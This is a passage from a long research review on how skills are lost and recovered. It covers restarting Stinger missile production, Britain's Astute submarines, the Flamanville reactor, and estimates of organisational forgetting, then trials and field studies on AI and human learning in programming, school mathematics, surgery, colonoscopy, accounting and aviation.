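The Stinger is a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States had not bought one for about 18 years, because its stocks were full and the Army was planning a replacement. The United States has since given Ukraine more than 3,000 Stingers.

In Defense One's *Raytheon Calls in Retirees to Help Restart Stinger Missile Production* (2023), Raytheon's president says the company brought back retired employees in their seventies to teach new staff and took old test equipment out of storage. Workers build the missile by hand, as they did forty years ago, because automating the work would require redesigning the seeker, the part that finds the target, and getting the new version certified. He expected the restart to take about 30 months.

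Obsolete parts probably caused more of the delay in Stinger missile production than lost skill did, and contracts caused very little of it. Loidolt (2025), in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production*, reports that officials placed an order within 20 days of receiving the money in May 2022. But Selinger, in *Increasing Stinger missile production will take time, Raytheon CEO says*, reports that Raytheon's chief executive had already warned that suppliers no longer sold some of the components. Rocket motors were also scarce.

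One obsolete component was an infrared and ultraviolet sensor in the seeker. According to Selinger's *Stinger missile production to rise 50% by 2025, US Army says*, the Army expected missiles with a redesigned sensor to arrive from 2026. Loidolt gives mid-2026 as the earliest delivery date for the missiles ordered in May 2022. If the sensor delayed these missiles, new workers had about four years to learn assembly while engineers redesigned it, so training them may have added little to the total delay.

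Raytheon had not lost the skill completely, either. AFP's *Raytheon will not resume mass production of Stinger missiles until 2023* (2022) says the company had stopped making Stingers before a foreign customer ordered $340 million worth in 2021. Raytheon was working on that order when the war began, and the Army's figures imply that it was soon making about 40 missiles a month. Earlier foreign orders had also restarted the line, and those customers had supplied many of the scarce parts.

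The four-year wait for Stinger missiles is less unusual than it sounds. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* gives manufacturing times of 25 to 51 months for advanced weapons already in production, such as the Tomahawk. The Stinger is much simpler, though, so it should have been quicker to make.

Loidolt compares the Stinger with three other weapons that the United States sent to Ukraine.

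| Weapon | Orders before the war | Change in production, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stinger | No US order for 18 years | Little or none |
| Javelin anti-tank missile | Enough to keep the line barely active | Up 14% |
| GMLRS guided rocket | More than 26,000 from 2017 to 2021 | Up 40% |
| PAC-3 MSE air-defence missile | More than 1,000 from 2015 to 2021 | Up more than 100% |

The weapons with larger orders before the war did better, and Loidolt concludes that these orders mattered more than anything officials did once the war started. He acknowledges that four weapons are a small sample. Regular orders also preserve several things at once, including trained workers, suppliers and test equipment, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributes. The Javelin shows that a working production line with trained staff is not enough. Its makers struggled to increase output mainly because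 they could not get enough rocket motors, though they were also short of workers.

*Sustaining the Stinger* (Forecast International, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Raytheon was doubling Stinger production with German and Dutch partners. More people in more countries will therefore know how to make the missile than before the war in Ukraine. The missile's American successor should enter initial production by 2028, after which the United States may no longer need the skill that Raytheon's retirees came back to teach.

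### Britain's Astute submarines

Britain's submarine builders lost many experienced designers between finishing most of the design work on the Vanguard class in the 1980s and having to design its successor, the Astute, which the government did not order until 1997. In the meantime, employment at the shipyard in Barrow-in-Furness fell from more than 10,000 to a few thousand. The Ministry of Defence also cut its own technical staff and passed more responsibility to the contractor, so it was less able to notice when the work went wrong.

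The yard was also using three-dimensional design software for a whole submarine for the first time, and it began construction before the drawings were far enough along. By 2003 the project was in serious trouble, so the government and the builder, BAE Systems, renegotiated the contract and brought in Electric Boat, an American company that had kept designing submarines. Its engineers helped complete the detailed design and taught the yard how to plan and manage the work. The first boat joined the Navy in 2010, nearly five years late, and the first three were about £1.35 billion, or roughly 53%, over budget.

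*Learning from Experience* (2011), a study of the programme by John Schank and co-authors for the American research organisation RAND, attributes much of the trouble to the long gap in design work, along with poor management, the new software and the ministry's loss of expertise. It does not give each cause's share of the overrun, which would be hard to work out. An experienced team might have coped better with the software, for example, but would still have had to learn it.

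RAND's researchers recommend keeping a core of designers busy between major projects, for instance on studies and improvements to existing boats. The size of the core matters because experienced designers have to train the newcomers. In a hypothetical case where each designer can train two others in three years and nobody leaves, a team of 100 would grow to 900 in six years, while a team of 10 would need twelve years to reach 810. Laying off the last few experts can therefore do more harm than laying off the same number from a large team.

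A country with no experienced designers left has to rely on another country's, as Britain partly did for its Astute-class submarines. The American shipbuilder Electric Boat could help because the United States had kept designing submarines and was willing to share what it knew. Britain's investment eventually produced working submarines, and six of the seven planned had entered service by late 2025.

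### The Flamanville reactor

France had one of the world's most experienced nuclear industries when the state-controlled power company EDF began building a new type of reactor at Flamanville in Normandy in December 2007. But it had not started building a reactor since 1991. EDF expected to spend €3.3 billion and finish in 2012. By 2019 the estimate had risen to €12.4 billion, and the reactor did not supply electricity to the grid until December 2024.

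At the French finance minister's request, Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of a car company, wrote an independent report on the Flamanville nuclear reactor. *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville* (2019) found a widespread loss of skill in the nuclear industry after the long break in construction. Welding was an especially serious problem. Faulty welds in the pipes that carry steam from the reactor had to be redone, including some that were very hard to reach.

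Folz also blames an unrealistic original budget, weak project management, changing safety rules and a design that was far from complete when work began. Inexperience may have caused some of these problems, since people who had recently built a reactor would probably have made a better estimate. But the design also seems to have been hard to build. Chinese companies, which had been building reactors regularly, started one of the same design at Taishan in 2009 and had it running in 2018. They took about nine years, compared with seventeen at Flamanville, but were still several years late.

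EDF responded with a programme to rebuild the industry's skills, and several companies jointly opened a welding school near Cherbourg in 2022. Welders, at least, can get much of their practice in a workshop rather than on a reactor, which weakens the claim that only paid entry-level work can produce experts, though a school cannot teach people to run a large construction site.

The nuclear industry had foreseen that it could lose knowledge as staff retired. Buffett describes a conference in 2005 at which 24 countries discussed how to preserve that knowledge. The problem was particularly awkward for Germany, which planned to close its reactors. It would need competent people until the last one shut, but few students wanted to train for a profession that was about to end.

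### How fast factories forget

These large projects went wrong for many reasons at once, so economists have looked for cleaner evidence in factories that make the same thing repeatedly. Organisational forgetting is a firm's or industry's loss of know-how when production stops or experienced staff leave. Researchers usually measure know-how by experience, which is roughly the number of units a factory has built, with recent ones counting for more. The forgetting rate is the share of this experience that disappears each month. If E is the factory's experience, q the number of units it makes in a month and δ (delta) the forgetting rate, then:

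E(next month) = (1 − δ)E + q

Researchers estimate δ from records of the labour hours each unit took. Hours per unit should keep falling as cumulative output grows if the factory loses no know-how, but they can rise again when production slows if it does.

American shipyards built thousands of Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple, 1990) estimated that a yard lost about 25% of its experience a month. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Peter Thompson, 2007) found much less forgetting for the same programme, roughly 4% to 6% a month.

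In *Learning and Forgetting*, Lanier Benkard (2000) examined the Lockheed L-1011, a wide-bodied airliner. Deliveries fell from about 40 a year in the mid-1970s to about ten a few years later, and the labour needed per aircraft rose. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 4% of its production experience each month. The company had laid off many workers, so it had to train others when orders recovered. It had also introduced a new version of the aircraft, for which experience with the old version was only partly useful.

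These estimates differ greatly in practice. Suppose a factory stops production for a year, and that each doubling of its experience normally cuts the labour per unit by 20%.

| Study | Forgetting per month | Experience left after a year | Labour per unit on restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | 25% | 3% | 3 times as much |
| Thompson | 5% (midpoint) | 54% | 22% more |
| Benkard | 4% | 61% | 17% more |

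On the highest estimate, a year's break would erase nearly all of the factory's accumulated learning, while on the other two it would be expensive but manageable. Thompson's and Benkard's results roughly agree despite coming from different industries, so the lower rates seem a better guide, though two studies are too few to establish what is typical.

The formula also shows the value of keeping a production line open. At a forgetting rate of 4% a month, a factory that has long made 10 units a month has an experience of 250. If it closes for five years, its experience falls to about 22, and the first new unit takes 2.2 times as much labour as before. If it makes two units a month during those years instead, its experience falls to about 67, and labour per unit rises by roughly half. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the extra units cost and how likely the factory is to need its full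 capacity again.

None of these studies measured a shutdown lasting decades, and the formula gives absurd results if applied to one. At a loss of 4% a month, Raytheon would have kept less than 0.02% of its Stinger experience after 18 years, but it still had drawings, old equipment, retired staff and occasional foreign orders. The studies also measure how efficiently a factory works, not whether anybody still knows how to make the product.

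### Temporary loss or lasting decline

In all four industrial cases, orders dried up, experienced people left, and the customer found out how much was missing only after committing to a new project. NNSA is a partial exception, because it knew in 2000 that it lacked people and records, but it did not know that the records left out an essential detail.

These industries recovered their lost capabilities, but slowly. Restoring Fogbank production took about two years once there was a factory, and the Stinger's makers expected to need about four. Astute and Flamanville took longer and had much larger overruns. None of these losses stopped the country from producing other things or led to a wider breakdown. By the four measures of decline, each country temporarily lost the ability to rebuild something it had, then regained it. This is evidence against the strong version of step 5, in which a lost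 skill is gone for good.

But these examples make lost skills look more recoverable than they are, because they are all expensive projects that governments badly wanted and kept funding through years of failure. A company would often give up. Lockheed stopped making the L-1011 in 1984 and never built another airliner, so it never regained that skill. Passengers hardly noticed, because Boeing and Airbus were still making aircraft.

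Timing also helped, because Raytheon could still find people in their seventies who had built Stingers. If the war had come 20 years later, most of them would have been dead or too old to teach. The earlier arithmetic on delayed shortages raises the same concern, since a profession can lose its beginners decades before it loses its last teachers. Fogbank's engineers showed that a capability can still be recovered after that through records and experiments, but only if the records are good enough and there are people able to interpret them.

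### How far a halt in orders resembles automation

Recovering a skill lost to automation should be easier in one respect than restarting a missile line. When orders stop, a factory loses its suppliers, tools and customers as well as its workers' skill, whereas automation removes only the workers' practice. If a software company's AI system failed, its engineers would still have the code, the computers and paying customers. They would not have to spend years redesigning parts that nobody sells any more, as Raytheon did.

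But a loss of skill is easier to miss while the machines keep running. As with Fogbank, a process can work for years without anyone knowing why, and people notice the gap in their understanding only when somebody changes the process. An automated process that nobody understands could fail in the same way after a change of supplier or a software update.

The most important difference is that each of these industries lost a narrow skill while the wider profession continued to train people. NNSA lost its Fogbank specialists, but it could still call on chemists and engineers trained on other work. Electric Boat's designers and Raytheon's new recruits also came from a large industrial workforce. If AI took over beginners' work across all of engineering, fewer people might be able to relearn any particular skill. None of these cases shows how a society would recover from that.

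## Controlled experiments on learning with AI

If step 1 of the argument is right and beginners learn by doing the work themselves, those who get answers from AI should learn less than those who work them out. Researchers have tested this by giving AI to randomly chosen learners and then having all the learners take a test without it.

### Programmers learning a new tool

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports the trial closest to junior technical work. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as running a timer while other functions work. All the programmers could read instructions and search the web. Half also had an assistant based on the model GPT-4o, which could write a complete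 solution to either task. Both groups had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports average quiz scores of 50% with the assistant and 67% without it. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, so a typical programmer in the group without AI would have outscored roughly three-quarters of the other group. With only 26 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The assistant did not save a statistically significant amount of time, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four people without it ran out of time.

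The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the median programmer with AI ran into one. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them taught ideas that the quiz covered. This gives some experimental support to Stetskov's claim that juniors need to make their own mistakes, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned this part of the analysis in advance.

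They also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
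| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, while the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, slightly more than the programmers who had no AI. The people who had the assistant write everything finished about three and a half minutes sooner than the average programmer without it, but scored 28 points lower. Typing out the AI's code by hand was no better for learning than pasting it.

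These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Better programmers may have been more likely to ask about concepts, and might have scored well anyway. The random assignment shows only that access to the assistant lowered scores on average.

Anthropic describes the participants as "mostly junior", but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and only four had less than four years' experience. The trial therefore mostly tested experienced programmers learning an unfamiliar tool, Trio. They could probably have learned it later if they needed it, whereas a beginner has less general knowledge to help them do so.

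### School mathematics and quick tests online

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial ran in autumn 2023 over four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another could ask GPT-4 for help through an ordinary chat window, and a third used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints, which teachers had helped prepare, instead of answers.

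Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those working alone, but scored 17% lower on a later exam without AI. The hint-giving tutor raised practice scores by 127%, but its users did no better or worse on the exam than those who had practised alone. Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to how much the pupils using AI had learned. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist quoted by Lenharo, says that people in this position are "basically borrowing skills from the AI".

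In this experiment, the researchers decided which pupils could get answers, so the pupils' own preferences cannot explain the difference between the two AI groups. But the tutor also had the teachers' material, which may account for some of its advantage over the ordinary chatbot. Pupils who used the tutor did not suffer the harm done by the chatbot, but they did no better than pupils who practised without AI.

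A much shorter exposure can also lower performance. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 adults online for three experiments lasting about 15 minutes each. Some participants could use GPT-5 while working on fractions or reading questions. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more questions.

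The first experiment had a flaw in how it excluded weaker participants. The second corrected this, and people who had used AI solved 71% of the final fraction problems, compared with 77% for those who had not. In the reading experiment, the figures were 76% and 89%. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers to the fraction problems solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%.

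A few minutes with a chatbot are unlikely to have made these adults forget fractions. The AI users had practised less on the harder problems, and some may have stopped trying once they lost the help. In two of the experiments they skipped significantly more questions, and everyone was paid the same whatever their score. The results are therefore better evidence about effort than about lasting skill, especially as Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately afterwards.

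### Trials in which AI improved learning

Other trials found that people learned more with AI. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared a tutor based on GPT-4 with a well-taught physics class at Harvard. Over two weeks, 194 students learned one topic from the tutor and another in class. They learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. KQED, a public broadcaster, reports that the tutor encouraged students to try each problem before it revealed the answer, and used the same activities and feedback notes as the class.

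The trial compared the AI tutor with a class, so it doesn't show whether students learn more with AI than by working through problems alone. According to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), the researchers recommend using the tutor to introduce difficult material, which would leave more class time for advanced problem-solving and group projects.

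The largest trial covers 7,200 students at 19 universities over three semesters. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) invited lecturers in subjects such as statistics and data analysis to design AI tools for their own courses. Classes were randomly assigned to get the tools immediately or a term later. The tools included practice tutors, simulations and characters for students to interview.

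In exams without AI, the tools raised scores by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, depending on the method of analysis. A gain of that size would move an average student to about the 60th percentile. The estimates are imprecise enough that the effect could be close to zero or twice as large. Most of the lecturers made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before the tool gave an answer, but the trial was too small to show which designs worked best. Students in the other classes could presumably still use ordinary chatbots, so the trial may have compared well-designed AI with whatever students were already doing.

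Smaller trials point the same way. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The gains from AI and human tutoring were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other, which the researchers defined as equivalent. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a gain of 0.33 standard deviations among pupils revising for GCSE science, exams that English pupils usually take at 16. But only 644 of the 929 pupils finished, and more dropped out of the group without AI, which could have distorted the result.

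AI can also coach beginners in a manual skill. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviews three trials of simulated surgery, involving 281 medical students who had never operated. In one, students coached by AI did as well as those taught by a human expert, and in another they did better. A second review, *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, finds a small advantage for AI across four studies but rates the evidence as weak. Surgery is traditionally learned by apprenticeship, so these results challenge the idea that beginners can acquire tacit knowledge only by working beside an expert, although they do not show that a simulator could replace years in an operating theatre.

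*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) pooled 14 trials comparing students with and without AI. On average, AI raised later unaided scores by 0.19 standard deviations. One of the longer trials covered 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone, whose teachers used a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. These pupils gained 0.26 standard deviations. The average excludes studies of professionals and of adults recruited online, and therefore the negative results from Shen and Tamkin and from Liu and colleagues. It also excludes the Harvard trial, which Contractor and Reyes classify as comparing AI with a rival teaching method rather than with usual teaching.

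### Who does the thinking

The harmful tools usually supplied answers on request, while most of the helpful ones made learners attempt the problem first. Contractor and Reyes found that an ordinary chatbot could help too. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use GPT-4o scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, though the later figure is less certain.

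Most students who used the chatbot asked it to explain things, but about 9% mainly had it write the essay for them. Their essays were much better than those of students without AI, but this advantage had disappeared a week later, when everyone wrote another essay unaided. This group can have included only six or seven students, and they had chosen to use AI in this way.

Better evidence comes from six experiments, listed by Contractor and Reyes, that randomly assigned people to be steered towards different ways of using the same AI. In four, including the Turkish trial, people steered towards doing more of the thinking themselves scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. In the fifth, with 275 programming students in Munich, an AI tutor designed to guide them was no better than ordinary ChatGPT, and neither had a detectable effect on what they learned from a 90-minute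 exercise. In the sixth, written advice on using ChatGPT to learn made students paste in fewer questions but did not raise their scores.

People can still learn when they are given the answer. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised mathematics, some with solutions written by ChatGPT. Those given solutions improved by 17%, and those given no help by about 2%. Students have long learned from worked examples in textbooks. In the Trio trial, the two programmers who got code from the assistant and then asked questions about it had the highest scores. Learners can benefit from a supplied answer by working out why it is right, but they can also hand it in without reading it.

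Incentives probably affect whether people use AI for explanations or for answers. Among the undergraduates who used AI, 61% used it only for explanations and similar help. In the second fractions experiment, also 61% of the people with AI said they used it mainly to get answers. The undergraduates earned lottery tickets for correct test answers, while the online participants had nothing to gain by learning. The two groups differed in other ways, but Contractor and Reyes explain the pattern with a simple model. In this model, a student's own work normally produces both knowledge and a good essay. If AI writes the essay, the student's work produces only knowledge, so the student has less reason to make an effort.

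A junior employee may have even less reason, because her employer pays for finished work and may never test what she has learned. Telling her not to use AI may not be enough either. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about 35% and 25% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

The trials therefore support a narrower version of step 1. Beginners need to think problems through, but they can do so with AI's help and outside a job. The danger is greatest when beginners can submit AI's answer without understanding it and nobody checks.

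### From one lesson to a career

The Trio trial took about an hour, the Turkish sessions added up to six hours, and most courses in the university trial lasted a term, whereas becoming an expert takes years. If a junior learned a quarter less from every task, which is roughly the gap between the two Trio quiz scores, she would need about 13 years to learn what used to take ten. This would be expensive for her employer, but she would still become an expert. The five-step argument depends on a more serious failure, such as a junior who never learns to find errors and so cannot progress to harder work.

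The evidence covering longer periods is weaker because it does not come from randomised experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines millions of answers on a commercial mathematics platform during the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. It compares problems that AI could solve easily with other problems, and supervised work with unsupervised work. The results indicate that AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them. Other changes in how students worked could explain part of this, but the pattern suggests that the losses found in short trials are more than a brief reaction to a new tool.

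Almost all these trials tested students or people new to a task, so they provide little evidence about how the best practitioners develop. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of elite skill, finds that newer cohorts practise differently from older ones in a way consistent with using AI, but it does not establish that AI caused the change. Contractor and Reyes also cite a 2026 study of patent lawyers by Autor and co-authors, in which using an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps people need some expertise before they can learn much from AI's work. If the same pattern holds in other professions, AI could make existing experts better while doing little to train their successors.

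Most of the trials also used models weaker than those now available. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many studies, found no significant difference between older and newer versions of ChatGPT. This is probably because students' exercises rarely needed the newer model's extra ability. But at work, a stronger model can take over more of the job. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents that complete whole programming tasks to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because people would not have to think about what to ask. Better models might also be better tutors, but this would help only people who use them as tutors.

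All this evidence is about people failing to acquire skill, unlike the Polish colonoscopy study that Lenharo describes, which involved experienced doctors. Average learning could fall a lot without leaving a profession short of experts, because experts have always come from a minority of beginners. Half of the AI users in the Trio trial learned about as much as people without AI. If future senior engineers mostly come from that half, a big profession might hardly be affected, though Henrich's model suggests that a small speciality might be.

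## What happened to expertise in fields that automated early

In robotic surgery, most trainees learned too little, though a few still learned enough. Endoscopists, accountants, pilots and players of chess and Go have also worked with capable machines, or been outplayed by them, since before chatbots became common. Researchers have studied these people over months or years, much longer than most randomised trials of AI and learning last. But the causes are harder to establish, because people were not randomly assigned to careers with or without machines.

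### Robotic surgery

A surgeon controls a surgical robot's arms from a console across the room. In an open operation, the surgeon needs another pair of hands to hold back tissue or close the wound, so a resident (a doctor training in surgery) is useful while she learns. With the robot, one surgeon can control all four arms, and the resident's help becomes optional.

Matt Beane, who studies work and technology at the University of California, Santa Barbara, spent two years observing the effect on training. In IEEE Spectrum's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), he describes watching 94 operations, totalling 478 hours, and then interviewing surgeons and residents at 13 more teaching hospitals.

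*Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) gives the example of a senior resident who leads most of an open prostate operation lasting less than two hours. Six months later, she will be lucky to get 15 minutes at the controls during a four-hour robotic operation. The surgeon knows she needs practice, but also that she would be slower and make more mistakes. UC Santa Barbara reports Beane's estimate that residents get ten to twenty times less practice with the robot. Some robots have a second console for sharing control, but according to InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery*, Beane never saw a surgeon share it with a resident.

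A few surgical residents became competent by bending the rules, a practice Beane calls "shadow learning" in *Shadow Learning* (2018). Some specialised in robotics very early and neglected the rest of their training. Some rehearsed in their spare time, including one who watched a one-hour video about 200 times. Others found chances to operate with little supervision, for example by moving to a hospital where the senior surgeons knew less about the robot than the residents did.

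These methods had drawbacks. If a robotic operation goes badly wrong, the surgeon may have to remove the robot and open the patient up, and Beane thinks surgeons who had specialised early would be poorly prepared for this. Videos usually showed operations that had gone well, and simulators included too few of the ways errors can compound. Residents who operated near the limit of their ability learned from the struggle, but presumably put patients at some risk.

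InsideHook reports Beane's estimate that at most one resident in five succeeded at robotic surgery, even at top institutions. *Shadow Learning* concludes that the supply of experts was falling relative to demand. Beane's research is unusually direct evidence for steps 2 and 3 of the argument, because he watched beginners lose their part in the work and then found that few became competent. But American surgeons performed more than 693,000 robotic operations in 2017, 73% more than in 2012, so the number of experts could have risen without keeping up with demand.

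Hospitals may also have needed time to work out how to teach the new technique. In its curriculum, for example, UCSF (2025) expects residents to practise on a simulator whenever possible so that they can participate fully at the console. Beane's study covers only residency, and many surgeons then take a year or more of specialised training.

Beane reports that Callen Anthony, a researcher at New York University, found a similar change in an investment bank. Junior analysts downloaded financial data and passed it to senior partners, who used software to value companies without involving the juniors. One group ignored this arrangement and did the analysis together. They worked more slowly and made mistakes that were hard to catch, but the juniors learned the whole process. They also discovered that software packages the bank had treated as interchangeable could produce valuations of the same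 company that differed by billions of dollars.

In *Inverted Apprenticeship* (2024), Beane and Anthony add that senior people are also beginners when a new technology arrives. They need practice with it and usually control who gets that practice, so a junior may end up watching a senior learn. That part of the problem should ease once the seniors have mastered the tool. The surgeon would still have his other reason for keeping the controls, which is that he is faster and safer than the resident.

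### Colonoscopy

AI in colonoscopy may have weakened a skill that doctors already had, whereas robots kept surgical trainees from acquiring one. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

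*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software at the end of 2021. The software switched on or off automatically according to the date, so doctors still did many examinations without it. The study compared these with examinations from the three months before the software arrived. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

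Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before they began using AI and in 145 of 648 unassisted examinations (22.4%) afterwards. The true fall is plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him.

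Other changes happened at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have missed more growths. He also doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

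The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. In an earlier trial, this software raised detection by about a fifth. The same gain would have taken the Polish doctors from 28.4% to about 34%, but with AI they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, no better than before they had it. If heavier workloads or different patients reduced detection in the second period, that would explain the low rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI helps less than it appeared to in trials, because the doctors in those trials had already become worse at working without it.

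Lack of practice is an unlikely cause, because the doctors did almost as many unassisted examinations in the second period as in the first. A change in attention is more plausible. In an experiment cited by Budzyń and colleagues, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and this habit may have persisted when it was off. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so there is no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths, but these were too rare for a reliable comparison.

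Later research has not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
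|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the beginning, after allowing for differences between patients. But the estimates are imprecise enough that the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors also had about 17 more months of practice by the final phase, which may have hidden some loss of skill.

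The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. A habit of waiting for the software to point something out could reduce detection among doctors who still use it on some days, and fade among those who have stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) found no fall in unassisted detection over three years at a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the study team included developers of the software. A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors working without AI found more large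 adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers as those working with it. The letter attributes this to AI distracting doctors with trivial growths, which would be a fault in the tool rather than a loss of skill.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, argue that doctors may sensibly shift their effort from spotting growths to work the software cannot do, such as checking blind spots. They recommend regular sessions with the AI turned off, so that doctors can still manage if it fails. Such sessions may not be enough, however. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI, so if their skill really did fall, it fell despite plenty of unassisted work.

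### Accounting

The Polish clinics measured how well doctors performed without the software. An IT services firm learned how much its accountants had forgotten only after it took their software away. The software managed the firm's fixed assets, the things a business keeps for years, such as computers and buildings. Accountants spread the cost of an asset over its useful life, so a €10,000 server expected to last five years might count as an expense of €2,000 a year. The arithmetic is easy, but somebody has to know which rules apply and what to do if the firm sells the server early.

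*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a group of accountants whose managers decided to stop using a piece of software that had seemed to work well. Without it, the accountants could no longer do routine parts of their job, and they had to relearn this work while continuing to produce the accounts.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) explains how a whole department could reach this point. As the accountants relied more on the software, they followed what it was doing less closely, made less effort to maintain their own knowledge and checked its results less carefully. Their skills weakened, which gave them more reason to rely on the software. Workers and managers may not notice such a decline, because the accounts still come out on time.

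The firm's case is close to Burja's imagined Institute of Pottery, where nobody can tell that the skill has gone. But the firm could recover because other people still knew the rules of accounting. Recovery would be harder for a whole industry that used the same software and stopped teaching the rules.

According to Rinta-Kahila (2024), the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had left his team unprepared. He may well have been right about the benefit. In a hypothetical case, if a program saved 1,000 hours of work a year for ten years and staff then spent 2,000 hours relearning the job, the firm would still be 8,000 hours ahead. This calculation leaves out any errors the accountants failed to catch.

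One case cannot show how often this happens. It also leaves unclear whether workers lost the skill or never developed it, because anyone hired after the software arrived might never have learned the work.

### Aviation

An accounting department can usually take a few weeks to relearn a task, but a pilot may have seconds. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* explains why automation could make such moments more dangerous. Designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave the rest to people. The operator then has to watch a machine that rarely fails and take over when it does. Bainbridge pointed out that people cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. An operator who takes over in an emergency also needs more skill than usual, despite having had less practice.

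Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or training them on simulators. Neither is a complete solution. Nobody can program a simulator with an unforeseen fault, for example. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

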